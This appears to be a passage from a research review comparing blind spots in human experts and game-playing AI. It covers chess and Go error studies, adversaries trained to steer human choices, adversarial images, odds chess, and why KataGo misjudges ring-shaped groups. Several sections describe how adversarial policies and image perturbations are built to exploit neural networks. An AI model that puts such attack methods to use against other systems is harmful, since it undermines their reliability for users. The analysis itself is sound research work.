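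The difficulty of a position affected error rates more than the player's skill did. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, the weakest players made fewer errors than the strongest when the strongest faced positions where the share of bad moves was 20 percentage points higher. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, erred more often when 90% of moves were bad than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

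Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual errors in a sample where half the moves were errors, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on measures of the position's difficulty were 75% accurate, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve the prediction. Skill still matters, but its effect was hard to see in this sample because the positions varied enormously in difficulty. When the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, ratings alone gave 62% accuracy.

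The evidence on time pressure comes from amateur games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves. Error rates hardly changed until a player had less than about ten seconds left, then rose steeply. They ranged from about 5% to 7.5%, depending on skill, with ten seconds left and reached about 11% at every skill level when time had almost run out.

Players also erred more often on moves they thought about for longer, probably because they spend more time when they are unsure. They got about 4% of their nearly instant moves wrong, and more than 8% of those that took over three seconds. These figures can't show whether more thought would have prevented a particular error. A few seconds of thought in a three-minute game is also a poor comparison for KataGo's ten million visits.

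### Positions where skill hurts

Some endings occurred thousands of times in the amateur games, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players of different strengths in the same position. In most of these positions, stronger players made fewer errors. In several, skill made almost no difference, and in several others stronger players erred more often than weaker ones.

A deliberate choice does not explain this. In each position the researchers present where stronger players erred more often, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose. A move that gave up the win could only lead to a draw, so it had no later benefit. Faster play by stronger players does not explain the pattern either, because it remained among players who had at least ten seconds left and spent longer than usual on the move, although "longer than usual" meant more than 0.735 seconds.

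Anderson and colleagues suggest a parallel with children learning English, who often say "spoke" at first, switch to "speaked" after learning the past-tense rule, and later return to "spoke". A chess player might likewise learn a rule that usually works and apply it where it fails. The researchers expect still stronger players to get these positions right, but had too little data to check.

This is better evidence than the laboratory positions that human skill can introduce errors, because nobody designed these positions to produce that result. But the players were amateurs in very fast games, and the error lost them half a point, so this does not show that grandmasters have blind spots that beginners lack.

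Error rates also varied with how a position was reached. Anderson and colleagues compared error rates in frequently occurring positions after the opponent's two most common previous moves. The rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10% of positions and by at least 20 points in more than 1%, although the correct move was the same. One possible cause is the Einstellung effect, since the previous move may draw attention to the wrong part of the board. Another is that players who reached the position by a sensible route understood it better.

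### Self-play programs in solved games

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases to measure the errors of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by self-play, in endings with three and four pieces. They tested its network alone and with search. The results are not directly comparable with the human error rates above, which come from endings with up to six pieces.

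In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu examined complete games instead of endings. They trained small programs by AlphaZero's method to play Connect Four and Chomp, and checked the programs' moves with exact solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

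The table shows the results for programs that learned only by self-play and for others that also received the solver's best moves during training. In Chomp, the percentages cover only positions in which the player could force a win. The last column covers positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Correct moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in random positions |
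|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | self-play and solver | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | self-play and solver | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | self-play and solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

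The Connect Four figures include more errors than the definition used for chess endings would, because the solver also counts a move as an error if it delays a win or hastens a loss. Kong and colleagues print one 39-move game in which the program played both sides. The solver counted eight moves as errors, but only five changed the result under perfect play. The first of these five was the opening move, when the program chose the sixth column instead of the middle one and turned a win into a loss. The last was move 22, and the program played perfectly after that.

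Most of the errors in the printed games came early. In Connect Four, the self-play programs usually made their first mistake on the first or second move. On both rectangular Chomp boards, they missed the winning first move in every game. In the printed game on the 10×11 board, the program missed a win on each of the first three moves and then played a winning move whenever it had one.

On square Chomp boards, by contrast, the self-play programs made no mistakes in the printed games. The first player can win easily by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then answering each move in the row or column with the same move in the other. The program used this strategy. No such simple strategy is known for rectangular boards in general.

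Kong and colleagues suspect that self-play misleads these programs. If one side makes a losing move and the other fails to punish it, the program learns from a game in which the losing move led to a win. In Connect Four, the player to move went on to win from 117 of 814 positions that were lost against perfect play. The researchers did not vary the amount of search or the network's design, so the experiment does not show how much of the weakness comes from these misleading games.

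Training with the solver did not always produce reliable knowledge. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the program trained this way played perfectly in all 60 games from the starting position but failed in 6 of the 35 random positions. This looks like a brittle representation, although 35 positions is a small sample.

None of these programs played against people, so they may not have been superhuman. They trained on only 7,000 to 14,000 games, so their error rates are a poor guide to KataGo's. But they show that a program trained by self-play can make mostly sound moves without finding the correct first move, even in Connect Four, where a person can memorise it.

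### Chess positions that engines misjudge

The drawn ending with the bishop is a simple example of a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold off the stronger side forever. A fortress can mislead a chess engine (a program that analyses chess) if the engine counts extra material as an advantage and its search stops before the point where that advantage turns out to be worthless. A person can see, without calculating any particular sequence of moves, that the king will never leave the corner. An engine with a tablebase can look up this ending, but many fortresses have too many pieces to be in a tablebase.

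Engines can also fail because, to save time, they search less deeply into moves that seem unpromising. *Chess AI* (2021) tested the engine Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed position in which White can force checkmate. At a nominal search depth of 30 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player), Stockfish still rated Black ahead by the equivalent of 2.84 pawns. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the checkmate was 30 half-moves away, but Stockfish did not find the right first move until depth 37. The winning move was among those it had searched less deeply.

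More search solved the chess puzzle, whereas KataGo still chose losing moves in some ring positions after a billion visits. A checkmate 15 moves away is also very hard for most people to find, so a beginner would not have avoided Stockfish's failure.

Newer versions of an engine can also correct the errors of older ones. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) re-examines a game that Stockfish 8 lost to AlphaZero. After one of its moves, Stockfish 8 rated its own position as better by 0.38 pawns. Stockfish 14 rated the same side as worse by 1.12 pawns and identified the move as a crucial mistake. Old examples of positions that defeat engines are therefore weak evidence about current engines. This applies to Plaskett's Puzzle too, since Stockfish 14 is five years old and newer versions may solve the puzzle much faster.

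Researchers can find some errors without a stronger judge. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares an engine's evaluations of positions that logically should have the same value, and reports that Leela Chess Zero sometimes evaluates such positions differently. When two evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, but the check does not show which one or whether the mistake would ever lose a game.

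### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Nobody has solved Go on a full-size board, so researchers judge professionals by comparing them with stronger programs. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) does this for 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals. For each move, it measures how much lower the program's estimate of the winning chances was after the professional's move than after the program's own preferred move. If the estimates were 52% and 55%, the professional had lost 3 percentage points. The average loss was 3.49 points, and the median was 1.68.

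The professionals did not improve much just from seeing AlphaGo's moves in 2016. They improved after October 2017, when Leela Zero and other free programs let them try any move and see the program's reply and its evaluation of the position.

A larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), covered 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that professionals made significantly better decisions after AlphaGo. According to Scientific American, the quality of their moves had stayed about the same for the previous 66 years. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, new moves were worse on average than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better decisions.

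A competitive Go player disputes this reading in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an undated blog post. The 2023 study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found no improvement after that point. A full game lasts about 240 moves. According to the player, professionals spend most of the first 60 on corner sequences they know by heart, and the decisions that matter come later. Professionals may therefore have memorised the openings the programs play most often without understanding Go any better.

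The 2023 study tested for memorisation by looking at moves played after a game reached a whole-board position not seen before. The player replies that this test doesn't work in Go, because people memorise corner sequences separately. One of the player's own games reached a new position on move 7, but both sides were still playing memorised sequences at move 36.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found that professionals' moves improved after Go programs became available. But their data consist of 750,990 moves from 25,033 games, exactly 30 per game, so their result is evidently about openings too and cannot be used to answer the objection.

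The player is right that these studies show better openings more clearly than better play in general. The claim that professionals have not improved later in the game is harder to support, partly because, as the player also points out, small mistakes change the winning chances much more when the game is close. On an empty board, taking one point of compensation away from White lowered a program's estimate of White's chances from 60% to 44%. Later, when one side is far ahead, a one-point mistake barely changes the estimate, so the measure could miss real improvement after move 60.

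### When a safe move counts as an error

Counting lost points instead of lost winning chances avoids that problem but creates another, as one study found. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) compared 200 recent professional games with 200 from tournaments between programs. It used KataGo at 1,000 visits to evaluate moves and counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points.

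By this count the programs were much worse, with errors on 21.0% of moves against 5.0% for the professionals. But programs of this kind try to win, usually regardless of the margin. A program that is 30 points ahead may give up four points to settle a dangerous fight, which makes its win safer but counts as an error under the score-based measure. Programs also tend to keep playing lost games that a professional would resign, and their hopeless invasions add more errors.

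Cerioli and colleagues then counted only the moves played before either side's winning chances first rose above 90%. The programs' error rate fell to 2.1%, while the professionals' was 4.4%. Similarly, KataGo is not necessarily making a mistake when it gives away points to an adversary while it has a huge lead, but it is making one when it fails to save the ring.

The second comparison may favour the programs. Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate approached 15% between moves 170 and 190. Most of the programs' games stopped being close soon after the opening, so early, easy moves probably count for more in their average. The programs' error rate stayed low at every stage, which supports the paper's conclusion, but fewer games remained at the later stages. The programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so 2.1% isn't an error rate for superhuman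 play.

Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge two further drawbacks of using KataGo as the judge. It may favour programs that work as it does, and it can be badly wrong about some groups of stones. If KataGo and a player both misjudge the same group, the comparison will record no error.

A strong engine can also misjudge which move is best for a weaker player, because its evaluation assumes strong play for the rest of the game. Shoresh and Loewenstein had a strong version of Stockfish choose between the moves suggested by their two chess networks. The pair scored at most 0.50, compared with 0.80 when the selector simulated the networks' own play. A professional who avoids a complicated move that KataGo rates higher may likewise be choosing sensibly.

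Cerioli and colleagues also looked for changes in style between 1980 and 2026 by measuring "tension", meaning how strongly the fates of different groups and disputed areas depend on one another. Professionals now leave more of these fights unresolved at once, as strong programs do. The measure covers the first 200 moves, so this is some evidence against the view that programs changed only the memorised openings. However, this is a change in style, and more tension does not necessarily mean better play. The rise also began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so learning from superhuman programs can't explain all of it.

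### Can a whole profession share a blind spot?

The opening data suggest that experts can overlook better moves for decades. Professionals studied openings intensively throughout that time, and their careers depended on improving, yet the measured quality of their play hardly changed. It rose within a few years of superhuman programs becoming available. Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo's moves made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

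Competition had not corrected these errors, probably because professionals mostly played one another. If both players believe that a good move is bad, neither will play it, so neither will lose by ignoring it. A program in self-play has the same problem when its only opponent shares its mistakes. Both needed an opponent or teacher that played differently. For KataGo this was the adversary, and for professionals it was programs that had learned without human teaching.

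These errors were much less serious than KataGo's. Professionals typically lost a few percentage points on a move, and no beginner could have exploited this to beat them. These figures are averages over ordinary games, so they are weak evidence about the worst error a determined opponent could provoke. We also can't tell from them which kinds of position professionals had misjudged, so some of the improvement may come from many unrelated corrections instead of one shared blind spot.

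How well the correction carries over to new positions is still disputed. If professionals mainly memorised better corner sequences, they resemble KataGo, whose practice on known rings did not protect it from new ones. But professionals could also use the programs to try alternatives and see why a move failed, and some may have learned ideas they can use elsewhere. Testing this would require positions where the same ideas apply but that are not in the sequences they studied.

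## Attempts to exploit human decision-makers

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it for about a million games. Nobody has attacked a human expert this way. In the closest experiments, researchers trained an adversary on a model of human choices, showed people images altered to fool neural networks, or had a chess program play strong humans after giving up a piece.

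### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained adversaries to influence people in three simple tasks. An adversary needs too many trials to train directly against people, who respond slowly, so the researchers first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices from records of ordinary play. They froze this network, trained the adversary against it, and tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

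In the first task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times, and some choices earn a cent. The adversary sets the rewards in advance to steer the person towards a target side, but it must place exactly 25 on each side. The predictive network was trained on data from 484 people. The 157 people who then faced the adversary chose the target side 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the predictive network.

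The adversary succeeded by placing rewards on the preferred side when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to find them. In one simulation, the predictive network tended to try the other side once, get no reward and switch back. The adversary put a reward on the other side immediately after each such attempt.

This steering did not necessarily reduce people's rewards. Someone who always chose the preferred side would collect all 25 of its rewards, and someone who chose at random would also expect 25. The 70% therefore measures how much the steering influenced people's choices rather than how often they made mistakes.

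The second task did measure mistakes. People had to press the space bar when a common symbol appeared and do nothing when a rare one did. The rare symbol appeared in 10% of the 350 trials, and the adversary chose when to show it, without information about how the person was doing. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third task, the person was an investor who received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to a partner. The amount sent tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. One adversary played the partner and was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously early on, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalise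 earnings, narrowed the gap between the two players in games with 155 people. An investor could always send nothing and keep all 200 units, so the rules limited how much an adversary could take.

An adversary does not have to be a trained network. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to compare how well quantitative models of choice and general psychological principles can be used to influence people. The organisers paired each of 3,521 people with one algorithm in the two-sided reward task. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) describes an entry that rewarded choices of the preferred side in a regular pattern, with gradually longer gaps between rewards. If the person tried the other side, the algorithm at first gave no reward there and suspended the pattern.

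*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should also consider human behaviour when they test people who make decisions with AI advice. As an example, it introduces an attack that works through timing.

These experiments show that an adversary can learn to influence people without practising on them. But the participants were doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments, so the results are weak evidence of how badly an expert might fail.

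### Images that fool networks

An attacker with access to an image-recognition network can change a picture's pixels slightly so that the network names the wrong object. The change usually looks like faint noise to a person. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether such changes also affect people.

The researchers designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. In the main test, no pixel value changed by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds and then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. For comparison, the researchers also turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, so that it kept its strength but no longer matched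 the image.

The ten networks got every altered image wrong, but only because the researchers had discarded any image that didn't fool all ten. Two other networks provide a fairer test. They correctly identified 6% to 17% of the altered images, depending on the network and the type of object, and 85% to 95% of the images in which the alteration was upside down.

People were much less affected. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the alterations raised people's error rate in this experiment by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down versions. There was also some evidence that the alterations pushed people toward a particular answer, as well as making the picture harder to recognise. In another test, with slightly stronger alterations of up to 40 levels per pixel, people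 had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an aeroplane a cat or a dog. They chose the answer the attacker wanted more often than chance.

More time did not entirely remove the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, and the error rate was 13.5% with the alterations and 8.9% with the same alterations turned upside down. They acknowledge that the alterations may simply have hidden useful details.

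Their main experiments used fainter alterations and had no time limit. Nearly 400 people in each experiment compared two versions of the same picture and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. In one experiment, which changed each pixel by at most 2 levels, people's choices matched the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations matched it 85.3% of the time.

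Even the 52% is not an error rate, because there is no right answer to which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat. When people had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

These effects may be small partly because the attack was poorly chosen. The researchers could calculate how each pixel affected their networks, but they could not do the same for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people with unlimited time resisted the alterations. People may be more robust than the networks, perhaps because the brain has feedback connections that the networks lack. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different alterations.

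Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to resist small alterations. Changes designed with these networks had a much larger effect on people. At the largest strength reported, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture, while changes of similar size designed with ordinary networks had very little effect. Veerabadran and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who fitted a network to face-sensitive neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. The alterations, which were not subtle, affected both monkeys and people.

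A better model of the victim therefore seems to produce a stronger attack. But it is hard to tell when such an attack has caused an error. If a picture of a cat is altered until almost everyone sees a dog, it may have become a picture of a dog. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that altered images that fooled leading networks often fooled people too, and argued that standard tests may therefore understate how close networks are to human performance. This uncertainty does not arise with KataGo, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

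### Chess programs that give up a piece

Odds chess, in which one side starts without a piece, comes closer to an attack on experts. Special versions of the self-play program Leela Chess Zero now beat grandmasters despite this handicap. The table gives Leela's score, counting a draw as half a point. Hikaru Nakamura is one of the world's best fast-chess players, and Jeffery Xiong is also an elite grandmaster. Blitz games give each player a few minutes, and bullet games give less.

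| Leela starts without | Opponent | Human's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 |
| a rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| a rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| a queen, against an opponent without a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
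| a queen | Nakamura | bullet | drawn match |

The Nakamura results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers. The other results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

Matthew Sadler, also a grandmaster, says that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds chess than finding the best moves. Leela often has to make its position even worse, for example by giving up more pawns, to get winning chances. Shin Jinseo found that KataGo's play lacked this kind of gambling.

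*Search-contempt* (2025) provides clearer evidence. With the usual search method, Leela got better at odds chess as it examined more positions, but only up to a point. After that, it began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess, so the developers had to limit the search. A new search method made the odds programs about 150 rating points stronger against people online.

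Leela does not seem to rely on a particular human blind spot either. In the Jerusalem tournament, where players had 90 minutes, Leela won mostly through deep tactical complications, and the decisive mistakes were rarely obvious. No one who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. A player who keeps a large advantage will get a high score, so this doesn't prove that winning requires near-perfect play. But the scores fit the description of Leela reducing its disadvantage through its opponent's many small errors and one serious one.

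The odds programs are also strong players, unlike KataGo's adversary, which loses to novices. They exploit people's tendency to make mistakes in complicated positions, especially when short of time. Their settings reflect the opponent's expected strength and the size of the handicap, but the programs don't target one class of position that a person repeatedly misjudges.

More thinking time helps people a great deal. From Leela's rook-odds results, Kaufman estimated that people played about 600 rating points better in the 90-minute games than in blitz, after adjusting for the strength of Leela's opponents. They had about 25 times as long to think, assuming 40 moves per game. KataGo needed about 2,400 times as much search to reduce its losses against the cyclic attack from 97.3% of games to 72%, an improvement of about 460 rating points. The comparison is rough, because different people played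 the blitz and long games.

Sadler's figures don't show the same benefit from extra time. Leela scored about 92% at knight odds in bullet and blitz and 93% in the slower rapid games. But there were only 61 rapid games, and the players may have differed in strength. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman estimates that Nakamura would have roughly even chances at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Nakamura lost the blitz match 14–2, and another participant in the discussion doubted that the extra time could make so much difference.

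By 6 December 2025, the odds programs had played more than a million games online, about as many as KataGo's adversary played in training. But these games were not a comparable search for errors, because they were against many different people, who could learn between games, and the developers made networks for particular handicaps, not to beat a particular person.

### If a professional could be copied and reset

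Someone who fails a test may lack the ability it measures, or the test may have prevented them from showing it. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), calls the underlying ability competence and the observed behaviour performance. Infants, for example, drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

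Firestone argues that researchers should consider such limits before concluding that people and machines differ in kind. They can impose human limits on machines, impose machine limits on people, or give each a task that suits it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the same distinction and cites later work showing that a task's incidental demands can hide what a model can do.

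*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested people under a machine's constraints. Image-recognition networks often confidently identify strange patterns as familiar objects, partly because they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. The researchers showed 200 people 48 such patterns and asked which of two labels a network had chosen. People were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another group was asked only to choose the best of all 48 labels for each picture, and 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

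Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the wrong labels were often too easy to reject. For a picture of an orange curve that a network had labelled a volcano, they offered people alternatives that share that feature, namely a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. With harder alternatives like these, people's agreement with the network fell to near chance. Zhou and Firestone's result shows that people can see some of the resemblances the networks use, but not that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

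The case for a fairer comparison is stronger in Go. Suppose researchers could copy Shin Jinseo, erase the copy's memory after each game, and find out how likely he was to play each move in any position. An adversary could play a million games against the copies and look up Shin's probable replies hundreds of times before each move. No copy would remember having lost to the same plan before. It would be surprising if such a search found no weakness.

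No professional plays nearly as many games in a career as the adversary behind the cyclic attack played in training. A professional who played 100 official games a year for 50 years, plus five practice games every day, would play about 96,000 games. The adversary played roughly ten times as many, or about a million. A professional's opponents also change, mostly try to play well, and rarely devote themselves to finding one person's worst mistake.

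The kind of position matters as well as the number of games. Firestone describes experiments in which people and networks tried to recognise objects from small pieces of a picture. People's accuracy dropped suddenly when the pieces became slightly smaller, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people, and when Funke and colleagues chose pieces to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

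Dezfouli and colleagues saw something similar with their adversaries. The adversary trained on human choices steered the predictive network 76.4% of the time, but a simple learning algorithm only 55.2% of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm steered it 73.4% of the time, but the network only 58.1%. For the same reason, a person's wins against KataGo's adversary are weak evidence about that person's weaknesses.

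But even if a search against Shin succeeded, it might not reveal a blind spot. A copy of Shin reset to the same state might often make the same moves, so an adversary that had won once could win again by largely repeating the game. Researchers would have to vary the openings or show that another player could use the same plan, as Pelrine did against KataGo.

### What unequal effort does not explain

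One reply is that people learn during a match. Xiong lost to Leela overall on the first day of the queen-for-knight challenge but finished the match ahead, 20–14. He said earlier practice in bullet games at queen odds had helped. The evidence is limited, because several other grandmasters failed and Xiong was the one who eventually won the prize. But erasing a champion's memory of lost games would remove one of their main defences.

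KataGo can also learn if its developers continue its training, as the nine-round experiment showed, so freezing it is partly the experimenters' choice. Testing a frozen copy is still fair for a program that people download and use without further training. Testing a person with no memory of earlier games would show how well they play without that memory, but not how exploitable they are in an actual match.

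The stronger reply is that amateurs can defend against the ring attack without practising against the adversary. The adversary used the million games to find positions where KataGo makes this mistake. That search didn't change KataGo's network or make the positions difficult for people, so it doesn't explain why KataGo gets them wrong.

The usual limits on performance do not explain the mistake either. KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, can choose any legal move, and can search for over an hour. Firestone discusses a similar case in which nine image networks performed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, although people find this easy. The networks could learn other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another. Neither poor human eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels could explain the difference between the networks and people.

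Training may explain part of KataGo's failure. Image-recognition networks that identified objects by texture began to use shape after researchers trained them on pictures in which texture was useless. But KataGo remained vulnerable to new rings after being trained on others, so lack of exposure does not fully explain the failure.

The experiments have found no class of positions that beginners handle well but a top professional repeatedly loses. However, no one has searched for human blind spots nearly as hard as for KataGo's. This difference weakens the claim that human experts have no comparable blind spots more than it weakens the evidence that KataGo has them.

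Researchers could train a network to imitate one professional's moves, train an adversary against it, and ask a person to learn its winning plan. Networks that imitate human chess players already exist, including the one Shoresh and Loewenstein used. The main problem is that a model trained on ordinary games may be wrong about unusual positions, so the adversary could find the model's blind spots instead of the professional's. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing the attack on people, adding their responses to the data, and retraining the model. But a professional might remember the previous rounds, and would have time for only a tiny fraction of a million games.

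## What players and programs represent when they fail

KataGo's search applies the rules of Go exactly, so the network only has to learn what positions are worth. It misjudges the worth of positions with rings. The network may have no correct way of judging whether a ring will survive, or it may have a generally sound way of judging groups that fails on rings.

The gift attack, which relies on the rule against repeating a position, also exposes a failure of judgement. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he switched between versions of the rule. He suspects the network has overgeneralised. The same shape comes up fairly often in normal games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, so ignoring the rule nearly always gives the right judgement.

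### Counting round a ring

Wu has a similar explanation for rings. He suggests in *Ars Technica article about go*, posting as lightvector, that the network evaluates a group by something like moving along its stones in every direction, adding up liberties or eyes until it reaches the end of the group. He calls this an oversimplification, but it fits the way a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points. At each stone, the network could take a running total from the neighbour on one side, add that stone's liberties and pass the result to the neighbour on the other side.

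Suppose a line of black stones has four stretches, A, B, C and D, with 2, 1, 1 and 2 liberties, and no liberty touches more than one stretch. Counting from A gives running totals of 2, 3, 4 and 6. The line ends at D, so the count stops at the correct total, 6. The method also works for a group with branches, because every branch ends. But if D also connects to A, the total of 6 passes on to A, which adds its 2 liberties again.

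| Stretch | Its liberties | Running total, first time round | Running total, second time round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Suppose the ring is in a capturing race with a white group that has eight liberties, and the two groups share none. The ring loses the race with six liberties but would win easily with 12, so a network that relied on a total of 12 would rate the ring as safe and give KataGo no reason to defend it.

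Counting an eye twice is even more misleading, because a group with one eye then appears to have two. Two eyes almost always mean that a group is alive, while the value of extra liberties depends on the neighbouring groups. Wu reports that the programs seem to misjudge eyes in the same way, and he advises researchers to look for the error there first.

A correct count needs a record of the stones already visited. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write a procedure that follows connections without keeping one. The procedure works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Keeping the record takes more of the network's capacity, and training does little to encourage this because large rings are very rare and some have enough liberties or eyes to survive anyway. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to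 recognise them.

In Go Magic's interview, Wu gives a second example of a rule that fails on rings. Players call an eye false if the stones around it are not properly connected, so that the owner may eventually have to fill it. By a common rule of thumb, an eye away from the edge is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But in a ring, the stones on either side of the eye may also be connected through the rest of the ring. Two eyes that look false can then keep the group alive, in a shape players call a two-headed dragon.

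This second rule would make a program treat a safe ring as lost. The cyclic attack depends on the opposite error, treating a doomed ring as safe, and double counting explains that error better.

### Objections to the theory

One participant in the online discussion with Wu doubted that his theory fully explained the failures, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his theory. KataGo handles inside liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be what matters. He had also edited many of the misjudged positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the misjudgement went away.

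Another difficulty is that KataGo doesn't have to count every liberty itself. Its network receives liberty counts as an input (Du 2023, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*). The input covers only groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network could still overcount the liberties of a ring that has six. But KataGo often remains confident until one move before the capture, when the ring has very few liberties left and the input gives the correct number.

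Double-counted eyes could explain this late confidence. A group with two real eyes can have only two liberties and still be safe, so a low liberty count would not contradict the network's mistaken evaluation of the group as safe. This is a reason to prefer the eye-counting version of the theory, at least for the last moves before the capture.

Wu had argued that a convolutional network would easily learn the faulty count because it passes information from neighbour to neighbour. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained can relate distant points directly, yet it misjudged rings too. This weakens Wu's explanation of why networks learn such a count, although a transformer could also learn one that fails on loops. It doesn't refute a prediction of his, because he had said beforehand that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. Local processing may still be part of the cause,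 since the network that Ju and colleagues built from both convolutional and transformer layers lost far fewer ring positions than a purely convolutional one.

The adversary's training did not create the weakness. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, lightvector dates Wu's tests of other self-play programs to about 2020 or 2021, before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary.

All this evidence comes from changing the board and watching the output, and nobody appears to have found the faulty count inside a network. Wu was more than 70% confident that the theory was broadly right before anyone had tested a transformer.

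### What changes inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo's network using pairs of nearly identical boards, like the pair described at the start. One board in each pair had a complete ring, and the other had a broken or incomplete one. Each main layer of the network produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. The researchers compared these numbers between the two boards, layer by layer. KataGo did no search in these tests.

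They used three such pairs: one built by hand, one taken from a person's game against KataGo, and one adapted from a game against the adversary. The ring was doomed in the first two and safe in the third. They made the second board of each pair by changing the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving one stone one point. The best moves and the fate of every group stayed the same.

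At layer 26, about two-thirds of the way through the network, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the paired positions. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The same two channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly in the pair where the ring was safe. They showed nothing unusual in a fourth pair, where the ring was already broken on both boards and only an irrelevant stone was changed, so not every small change to the board produces the effect.

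The researchers also compared the 2022 network with a later version trained on rings, using the same board for both. Training on rings had changed the same channels that breaking a ring changes.

This makes it hard to take literally Tseng and colleagues' statement that the best programs "fail to represent" ring shapes. The 2022 network's evaluation differs according to whether a ring is complete. Since that evaluation depends only on the network's internal numbers, some of those numbers must also differ consistently between complete and incomplete rings.

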